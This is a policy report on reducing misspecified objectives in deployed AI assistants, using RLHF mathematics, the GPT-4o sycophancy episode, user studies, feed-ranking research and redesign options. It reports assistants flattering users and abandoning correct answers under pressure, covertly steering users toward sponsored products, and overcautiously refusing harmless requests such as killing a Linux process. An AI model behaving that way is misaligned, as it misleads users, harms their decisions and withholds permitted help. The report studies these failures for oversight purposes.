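# Regulatory tools for reducing objective misspecification in deployed text-based AI assistants

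## What a misspecified objective is and how assistants come to have one

An AI assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language or selects text for them to read, such as a news digest or a feed of posts. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that produces text a fragment at a time. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that offers the assistant to the public. One company can be both, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. Users are the people who ask the assistant questions or read what it selects.

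Every assistant has an objective, which is the measure that training, tuning or ranking pushes it to score well on. That measure is rarely what the operator cares about. A company may want its users to get good advice, but it cannot count good advice across millions of conversations, so it counts a measurable proxy, such as thumbs-up clicks or the verdicts of paid raters. The objective is misspecified where it diverges from what the operator wants. A familiar symptom is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support; an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for it. Reducing the mismatch through regulation requires knowing the several points at which the measure enters.

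### Where the objective comes from

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model completes documents but does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continued a line about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then went on to produce unrelated web text about an executive order, a gambling statute and plant breeders' rights. Predicting web text is also an objective, but it does not measure whether an answer is good.

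The developer next fine-tunes the model on questions paired with good answers, and then collects preference data. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and people pick the one they like best. This format is simple, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it may hide how strongly a rater preferred the chosen reply. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant's model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Companies usually repeat this sequence. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they keep revising the preference data and the reward models in production, so the objective of a live assistant can change from one version to the next.

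The operator then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The prompt steers the model's behaviour without changing what it has learned, but it can also introduce problems. Chat models in 2023 sometimes refused harmless requests, such as questions about how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Lambert attributes this partly to deployment settings like the system prompt.

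An assistant that selects content has another objective, its ranking score. The operator scores each candidate item, for instance by the predicted chance that the user will open it, and shows the highest-scoring ones. The score may be badly misspecified even when the language model that writes the summaries works as intended. Recommenders also change the users whose behavior they measure. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how such a system can shift the data it later learns from, and how the shift can grow with each round of training.

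### What counts as misspecification

The most useful definition here comes from *Alignment of Language Agents*, a DeepMind paper by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021). Misspecification is a designer's mistake in implementing the task, so that what the designer built (the design specification) differs from what the designer intended (the ideal specification). They use "specification" broadly to cover the reward, the training algorithm and the surroundings in which the system learns, and they trace the mistakes to three sources.

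An assistant's objective can be misspecified through its reward or its training data. The reward may contain a bug or leave out something nobody thought of at the outset. Text from the web contains biases and factual errors, and some of it now comes from earlier language models, so a new model may become more confident in old mistakes.

The training process can also cause misspecification, regardless of the data. Kenton and colleagues describe a question-answering system whose answers affect the world before the designer scores them against it. Such a system can score well by making its own predictions come true. Similarly, a news assistant scored on how well it predicts readers' tastes could score higher if those readers became more predictable.

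The remaining source of misspecified objectives is distributional shift, where the assistant faces situations that were absent from its training and that the designer never decided how it should respond to. For example, when asked which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that they were the ideas of a sleep furiously.

### How tuning turns a small bias into a large one

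Left to itself, reinforcement learning would push a model towards whatever scores highest, however odd. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The best solution has an exact form, which Lambert derives in a few lines:

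new probability of a reply = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z only makes the probabilities of all possible replies to a prompt add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

β is the brake on optimisation. Dividing by a large β flattens the differences between rewards, and the model stays close to where it began. Dividing by a small one magnifies them.

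Suppose a user asks an assistant for an opinion on a business plan that rests on a false assumption. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the assistant has only two possible replies. The accurate reply, which points out the flaw, has a starting probability of 0.80, and the flattering reply, which praises the plan, has a starting probability of 0.20. The reward model scores the flattering reply 0.15 higher.

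| Setting | exp(0.15/β) | Odds of flattery against accuracy | Probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.15 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| β = 0.05 | 20.09 | 5.02 | 0.83 |

The two tuned rows use the same reward and differ only in the brake. The rater bias behind that reward may also be small. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers one reply to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0.15 means that raters choose the flattering reply 54 times in 100, but after tuning, the assistant flatters in five conversations out of six.

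The penalty limits how far training shifts the model's behaviour, whichever direction the rewards push it. If the accurate reply had scored 0.15 higher instead, the same β of 0.05 would have cut flattery to about 1 per cent. A value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, since a developer who doubles both β and every reward ends up with the same model. Real training methods only approximate the formula, so it is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its exact size.

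In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting them. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. They then had a model draw several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose with the number of draws on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. The percentage does not carry over to any commercial assistant, because the prompts were constructed and the reward models were open ones. The direction of the effect seems more robust, because it matches what the mathematics predicts. Shapira and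 colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias towards agreement is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as happens with thumbs-up buttons.

A ranked feed also picks the top scorer from a batch. If one item in five is clickbait, and clickbait always scores higher than other items, a feed that shows the highest-scoring of ten random items will show clickbait 89 per cent of the time.

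The general pattern is Goodhart's law, which Kenton and colleagues quote in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) credits this wording to Hoskin in 1996 and lists Campbell (1969) and Goodhart (1975) as forerunners of the idea. The 2022 paper also measured the pattern in language models, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises it. As tuning moved the model further from its starting point, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declined. Companies use such measures because of that initial improvement.

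Lambert distinguishes Goodhart's law from overfitting, where a model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model does get better at the measure, but the measure was imperfect from the start. If raters tend to favour flattery, more ratings will only teach the model that preference more exactly.

### Three gaps behind one flattering reply

Kenton and colleagues' definition rests on the word "mistake", so it leaves out much that a regulator would care about. In the earlier business plan example, the user needed a warning but got praise, and there are three quite different explanations for this.

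The objective may differ from what the operator wants, which is misspecification in the strict sense. For example, an operator may want sound advice, but if raters prefer praise, the reward model learns to score praise highly. The operator can also lose from this, at least once customers notice, so it has some reason of its own to fix the problem when someone demonstrates it.

Alternatively, the operator got exactly what it wanted, but its wishes differ from the user's interests. This is a conflict of interest, not a technical failure. A company that lives on subscriptions or advertising may want more engagement (how often, how long and how intensely people use a service) than is good for its users, and praise may well bring them back. Kenton and colleagues ask whose wishes an assistant should serve, an individual's, a company's or all of humanity's, and whether it should be guided by people's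 instructions, preferences or well-being, but they leave the matter open. The methods developers use to shape a model's character do not settle it either, since Lambert observes that they can instil any trait, not only good ones.

A model can also learn the wrong goal when the objective is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this failure as a model staying competent but pursuing a goal that fitted the training cases and is wrong in new ones. In one experiment, they prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still asked "What's 6?" The samples were correct, but they fitted the rule "ask something first" as well as they fitted the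 intended one. Flattery could arise in the same way. If the users in the training conversations were nearly always right, agreeing with them and being accurate would earn the same rewards, so training would not distinguish between the two.

Kenton and colleagues would classify this last case as misspecification, specifically distributional shift. Shah and colleagues instead distinguish the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective they use, and the revealed objective that best describes how the system behaves. Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and misgeneralisation is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. This division seems better for legal purposes because an inspector can examine a reward model or a ranking score directly, but has to infer a revealed objective from the system's conduct.

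Even people close to a system cannot always tell misspecification from misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, which OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once produced detailed tips for stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected misgeneralisation because they thought the tuning had included few harmful questions. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded such tips, which would make the failure misspecification. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions had been noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

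A regulator who has only a transcript must guess why the assistant's objective is misspecified, and a remedy aimed at the wrong cause is wasted. If the law orders a company to bring its objective into line with its own intentions, a company that intended long sessions already complies. If the law orders a company to correct the reward, misgeneralisation survives because the reward was not at fault. More varied training situations would be more likely to fix it. A duty to serve users' interests does address conflicts of interest, but it also catches a company that made an honest measurement error, which should hardly be penalised like one that profits from the harm. These causes can occur together, which makes them harder to identify, but regulators still need to distinguish them.

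### A mismatch from someone else's model

Since misspecification depends on what the operator wants, the same model can be well specified for one company and badly specified for another. For example, a developer might tune a model on ratings of everyday chat, where raters reward warmth and encouragement. This may be close to what the developer wants for its own chat product. A tutoring company then licenses the model for a homework assistant. Its system prompt instructs the assistant to point out every error, but the assistant still tells pupils who defend a wrong answer that they have made a good point. The tutoring company now operates an assistant with a misspecified objective, even though it did no training, chose no raters and has never seen the reward model.

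The tutoring company's options are not good. It can reword the system prompt, which leaves the learned tendency in place, or it can fine-tune the model further. Lambert notes that much of the fine-tuning for applications now starts from models that have already gone through heavy preference tuning, and that these can be much harder to change than a model fresh from pretraining. His example is excessive refusal, so it is plausible but not shown that the same applies to flattery. The developer controls the preference data, the reward model and the value of β, but parents complain to the tutoring company. A legal duty on the operator alone would therefore bind a firm that may have no means of finding the cause. A duty on the developer alone is also a problem, because the developer may never have learned what the tutoring company wanted the assistant to do.

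## Finding out whether a deployed assistant is optimised for the wrong thing

A regulator that receives complaints about a flattering assistant, like the tutoring company, can read the replies but cannot see the training behind them. To find the cause, the investigator observes the behaviour, compares it with the operator's stated aim, looks for the signal that rewards the behaviour, and only then decides whether the cause is misspecification, a conflict of interest or misgeneralisation.

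| Step | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the behaviour | Replies to many test prompts; complaints; real conversations | Anyone can run test prompts; the operator holds the conversations |
| Compare it with the stated aim | Public promises and behaviour specifications; internal targets | Anyone can read the public documents; the companies hold the targets |
| Look for the signal | Reward signals and their weights; rater instructions; ranking scores; system prompts | The developer holds the training records; the operator holds its prompts and ranking scores |
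| Name the cause | Reward scores for good and bad replies; test results; launch decisions | The developer and the operator |

An outsider can complete much of the first row and part of the second. The rest depends on records only the companies have, so it helps to begin with a case where the company published some of what it knew.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained its GPT-4o update twice in one week, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update to ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving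 as they expected. They changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted roughly five days.

Comparing the behaviour with the stated aim is unusually easy here, because OpenAI had disowned sycophancy in advance more clearly than most operators will have. Its Model Spec, a public document setting out how it wants its models to behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI also described its goal for ChatGPT as helping users to explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities.

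OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it fits the Model Spec and whether users like it. The relative weights of these rewards affect the result. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot work out how much the clicks contributed.

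Before the release, OpenAI had conflicting evidence. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the new version despite the testers' concerns because users had reacted positively, a decision it later called wrong.

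The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model on the first of these. When the same proxy is used as both the reward and the test, a model that over-optimises it will score better. Good A/B results are therefore weak evidence that an objective is sound. An investigator should probably be suspicious if approval goes up after an update and accuracy does not.

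Misspecification seems the best explanation here. OpenAI had rejected the behaviour in writing, a new reward plausibly encouraged it, and the company withdrew a version that its test users had liked. Misgeneralisation is less likely because the flattery got worse just after the rewards changed. But the evidence about the rewards comes entirely from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in presenting the episode as an honest error.

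### Measuring flattery from outside

Without the company's help, an investigator has to start from the assistant's replies. One reply is rarely enough to show whether the assistant is optimised for the wrong thing, because personal advice has no set of correct answers to check it against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the answer "You did what's right for you". This answer contradicts what the user wrote but still tells them what they hoped to hear.

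The researchers gave 11 widely used models three sets of prompts and counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no side. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher on average. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the community had decided that they had. The models took the user's side in 51 per cent of these. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

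Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. A regulator setting a threshold based on it would have to specify whether the threshold was in percentage points or a relative increase. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, so the results describe an older generation of assistants.

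When there is no agreed correct answer, an investigator can also describe the same conflict to the assistant twice, once from each side. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with 1,591 pairs of descriptions. In about 25 per cent of the pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, told both parties that they were not in the wrong. At least one of the two verdicts in each of those pairs looks like flattery. Because the investigator does not need to decide who was right, this test is more useful to a regulator than a comparison with Reddit's opinion, which reflects the norms of one community.

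Some users have devised similar tests of their own. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Users noticed stock praise at the start of replies. They also gave the same prompt to rival chatbots, or reworded a question to see if the answer changed with the wording. One user who was building a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported every one.

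Complaints like these are good leads but a poor measure of how common the problem is. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy and estimated each theme's frequency by counting words. By that rough method, about 9.5 per cent of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 10 per cent was positive. Some people who welcomed the validation were dealing with trauma or isolation. Users who notice an assistant flattering them often already know the right answer. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments frequently described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and people who see it that way have no reason to complain.

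### What flattery does to users, and whether they like it

Cheng and colleagues tested whether an assistant's high rate of agreement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering assistant over eight turns.

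Flattery made participants more convinced that they were in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined dilemmas and by 25 per cent (about one point on a seven-point scale) in the live chats. It reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined dilemmas and by 10 per cent in the live chats. The live figures are more reliable because those participants were discussing their own conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had not. Participants' judgements did not depend on whether they believed the reply came from an AI or a human, or on whether its tone was warm or neutral.

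Participants nevertheless preferred the assistant that flattered them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and in the live chats were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return. Cheng and colleagues argue that this leaves developers with little incentive to fix the problem. The experiments do not establish that any of the 11 models became sycophantic because its developer trained it on users' approval.

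Naveed and Fain used system prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version put accuracy first, the soft-sycophantic one was supportive but could still disagree, the hard-sycophantic one put agreement above accuracy, and the baseline had no extra instructions. A simulated user then pressed each version to abandon its answers to factual questions. The objective version finished with 81.9 per cent of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6, the soft-sycophantic with 44.7 and the hard-sycophantic with 8.7. All four scored between 53 and 55 per cent on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the gap came from how easily each version gave way rather than from differences in knowledge.

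Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the baseline. Both teams found that people give lower ratings to an assistant that contradicts them. But Naveed and Fain did not find that people liked the sycophantic versions more than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable. In that case, an operator gains little approval by adding flattery to an ordinary assistant but loses approval by removing it. Approval ratings would also not distinguish the baseline from a version that gave up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure.

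The two papers differ on whether flattery changes minds. Participants changed their opinion in about 37 per cent of Naveed and Fain's discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. The different topics may explain the different results, since people have more at stake in a quarrel of their own than in a ban on single-use plastics. Naveed and Fain's experiment was also much smaller, with about 50 people for each version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. However, people lost confidence in their view in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent with the baseline, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' findings. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

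Neither paper isolates the effect of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Naveed and Fain's prompts changed the assistant's tone along with its readiness to agree. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their results do not show whether users would choose the less accurate assistant if they could see its mistakes.

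### Feeds that rank by engagement

An investigator can ask a feed's users directly whether they want what the ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they recorded the first ten tweets the ranking chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. The tweets the ranking chose were more emotional and more hostile towards political opponents, and users felt worse about those opponents after reading them. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose to those in the other set.

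Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. The engagement score can therefore increase time spent while doing badly on what users say they want. Whether the score is misspecified depends on which of the two Twitter was trying to achieve.

Outsiders could also look for the signal in this feed, because Twitter published code for its ranking in 2023. The ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement and weighted predicted replies up to 27 times more heavily than predicted likes. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting to explain a mismatch in the feeds of 715 American users. The accounts that people followed tended to express values like their own (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the ranking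 promoted from those accounts ran slightly against users' values (correlation −0.15). People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but their replies were a much poorer guide to their values, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that went against theirs. A ranking that weights replies so heavily could easily treat replies that disagree with a post as endorsements of it.

This is about as far as anyone can trace a signal from outside, and it is still not proof. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say the mechanism needs a causal test. They collected the feeds in autumn 2024, more than a year after Twitter published the code, so the weights could have changed by then.

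A randomised experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, who installed a browser extension that could change their feeds. Some kept the platforms' own ranking, while the others received one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts that appealed to both Republicans and Democrats, or one that added news from credible sources. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election.

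Across all five alternatives, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. An operator that claims any departure from engagement ranking would ruin its business should therefore have to show figures. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of ranking changes political attitudes a little, but it does not support the broader claim that engagement ranking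 makes people unhappy.

### Assistants that steer users towards sponsored products

Advertising gives an operator a reason to want something other than the best answer for the user. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Google has been extending them in its AI-generated search summaries since 2025. The paper also describes an earlier test in which the operator nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight at about twice the price, and most of the models recommended it.

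Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how an assistant's promotion of sponsored products affects real choices. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of Kindle titles. Participants could keep the book or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers secretly marked one book in five, chosen at random, as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because the marking was random, sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, so if participants chose them clearly more than 20 per cent of the time, the promotion must be the cause.

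| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The right-hand column shows the average percentage of the books participants named as promoted that were actually sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero. With persuasion, the rate was nearly three times that for the search page, but putting the sponsored books first in the assistant's list made no significant difference. Labels did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion. Only 22 per cent of the people who faced open persuasion reported any bias, though those who did could usually name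 the right books. Complaints are therefore an even worse guide to sponsored steering than to flattery.

The cause here is a conflict of interest. The models followed an instruction the experimenters wrote, without any retraining or change to a reward. An investigator who examined only the reward model would find nothing wrong, because the evidence would be in the system prompt and the advertising contracts. If the operator will not hand these over, a tester can still do a partial check by talking to the assistant as a user. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, so a tester could make the same product request with and without asking for a table and see whether the recommendation changes.

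### Naming the cause

Outside tests cannot reveal what a model's training rewarded. Naveed and Fain lowered one model's accuracy under pressure from 81.9 to 8.7 per cent by changing only the system prompt, so a very sycophantic assistant may have been trained with an ordinary reward model. A sensible first step is therefore to rerun the test prompts without the operator's system prompt. If the flattery disappears, the operator's instructions are responsible, and if it remains, the investigator has to look at the developer's training.

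The developer can then take the prompts that the assistant answers with flattery, write an accurate reply to each, and score both replies with the rewards and weights it used in training. If the flattering replies score higher, the problem is in the reward. If the accurate replies score higher and the assistant still flatters, misgeneralisation becomes a more likely explanation, although a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model can also preserve a habit that the model had before tuning. Only the developer can run this comparison, so a regulator would have to trust the result or find a way to repeat it.

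Even when a reward clearly favours flattery, one cannot tell from the reward alone whether the company intended this. Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' sample believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people using it, whereas OpenAI has described this as a mistake. Transcripts are equally consistent with both explanations. Internal targets, launch decisions and the company's conduct once it knew about the problem would be better evidence. Public statements can also go out of date. Salvi and colleagues point out that companies now experimenting with sponsored content once described advertising in chat as a "last resort".

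The evidence is weakest on long-term harm. Cheng and colleagues' participants had a single exchange or one short conversation, and they reported what they intended to do about a conflict, not what they later did. Naveed and Fain limited each discussion to seven turns, and Salvi and colleagues examined a single choice of book. Some Reddit users describe becoming dependent on an assistant's praise, but they chose to post about it, and lawsuits over deaths concern individual cases. An investigator can establish misspecification without resolving how much long-term harm occurs, because the definition does not require harm to a user. The size of the harm matters more for deciding how much trouble and expense a remedy is worth.

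## Choosing between stricter rules and redesign

An investigator who has found out why an assistant flatters users still has to decide whether the remedy is a stricter law or a redesigned assistant. In practice these overlap, because a law can improve an assistant only by getting a company to do something differently, though public debate tends to treat them as rivals.

Legislators can restrict who uses an assistant. The GUARD Act, an American bill described in Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate a relationship) for anyone under 18. A ban works even when nobody knows how to fix the system, but children lose the useful parts too. Legislators can also require a redesign. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail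 for Minors* proposes that chatbots have no human-like persona by default when they talk to minors. This approach assumes that someone knows a design that works. A disclosure rule, such as a requirement to label paid recommendations, only exposes the problem, and someone else then has to act on it.

How far a law should go in dictating design therefore depends on how well the available redesigns work.

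### What a redesign can change and what it costs

A developer that finds its reward favours flattery can change the reward. In the earlier business plan example, the reward model scored praise 0.15 higher than an honest warning, and with β at 0.05 the tuned assistant praised the plan 83 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer adds an accuracy reward that scores the warning 0.10 higher than praise. Praise then leads by only 0.05, and by the same formula its probability falls to 40 per cent. Doubling the weight on accuracy puts the warning 0.05 ahead and reduces the probability of praise to 8 per cent.

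Small changes in the weights can therefore have large effects, good or bad, which may be what happened to GPT-4o. A good accuracy reward is hard to find. A developer can build one for arithmetic or code, but advice about a quarrel with a sister can't be checked against a known answer, so the developer needs another proxy, which has its own errors.

Developers can instead train the model to follow a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. People or other models grade replies against the document, and training rewards the replies that comply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that legal rules, principles and methods can help to specify how AI systems should act. A specification might, for instance, hold an assistant that discusses pensions to the standards of a human financial adviser. But a good specification does not guarantee good behaviour. The GPT-4o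 update went wrong even though OpenAI was already rewarding replies that fitted its Model Spec, because that was only one of several rewards.

An operator that cannot retrain a model can still rewrite the system prompt, and this is the redesign whose drawback has been measured most clearly. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, the prompt that put accuracy first raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points but lowered satisfaction by 0.65 points on a five-point scale. They tested only one such prompt, and a more tactful one might reduce satisfaction less.

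In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to remove flattery from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by changing its internal activity. They had a model rewrite each reply step by step into seven versions, from strongly disapproving to strongly flattering. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find features that grew steadily stronger as the replies became more flattering. In the most successful variant, they set these features to zero while Llama wrote its answers.

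On 50 test scenarios, this variant scored 0.33, where 0 means the judge found none of the three signs of flattery it looked for and 1 means it found all three. A system prompt that told the model not to flatter also scored 0.33, and persona vectors, an older steering method, scored 0.43. No average was given for the unmodified model, so we can't tell how much flattery any of these methods removed. This variant was also the best of ten, the worst of which scored 0.48. Language models did the judging, and in another of the team's tests such judges correctly classified only 54 to 64 per cent of replies as flattering, neutral or disapproving.

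Steering can also have odd side effects. In the example Bohacek and colleagues chose to illustrate success, the user asked the model to choose between (A) "Major problem" and (B) "Not a problem", and the steered model rated the issue "more like C". For now, a regulator has little reason to require steering where a prompt works as well. The internal features look more promising for detection. A simple classifier using these features sorted 98 per cent of replies correctly, although the replies came from the same rewriting procedure the team had used to find the features.

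Other redesigns change the product's features rather than its replies. An operator can limit what the assistant remembers about a user, stop it from sending messages unprompted, or interrupt long sessions. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists memory of personal details and proactive messages among the features that make a companion chatbot feel like a social partner, so limiting them could plausibly reduce dependence, but there is little evidence that it does. The drawbacks are clearer, since a tutoring assistant is less useful if it can't remember which mistakes a pupil made last week.

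Users may also experience a sudden change as a loss. OpenAI and the companion app Replika both made their chatbots less emotionally expressive, and users of both protested and reported distress. Fraser and colleagues count this distress as a harm in itself and recommend that companies introduce restrictions gradually and with notice. OpenAI has since tried moving users to a less emotive model only when its system detects severe distress. Other users keep the warmer model, but OpenAI admits that it cannot yet detect distress reliably.

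The operator of a feed can rank posts by considered preferences, which are what users say they want when asked, instead of by clicks. When Milli and colleagues tried this on tweets, the new ranking contained less anger and partisan hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers. A real service couldn't survey users about every post, so it would have to predict their answers, and the prediction would become a new proxy. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, other alternatives to engagement ranking changed use of each platform by less than half a minute a day, though participants reported slightly worse experiences.

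These redesigns are good enough to be worth asking for, but none is reliable enough to write into a statute as the required method.

### Whether companies will do it unprompted

If companies can redesign their assistants, perhaps the law does not need to intervene. This argument is strongest for misspecification in the strict sense, where the operator wants to fix the fault. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within about five days without being ordered to. A regulator would have struggled to move as fast and would have lacked the reward data needed to find the cause. Models also change faster than statutes. The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD*, a commentary against the GUARD Act, cites a child-safety benchmark called KORA, on which GPT-4o (released in May 2024) scored 37 per cent and ChatGPT 5.4 (released in March 2026) scored 71 per cent.

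But OpenAI had corrected a sudden and conspicuous jump in flattery, and the ordinary level seems to get less attention. A year later, Naveed and Fain still found that GPT-5.4-mini sometimes sided with both parties to the same quarrel. KORA does not measure flattery. There were also lawsuits over deaths and new chatbot rules in Australia, California and New York during the 22 months between those two releases, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was voluntary.

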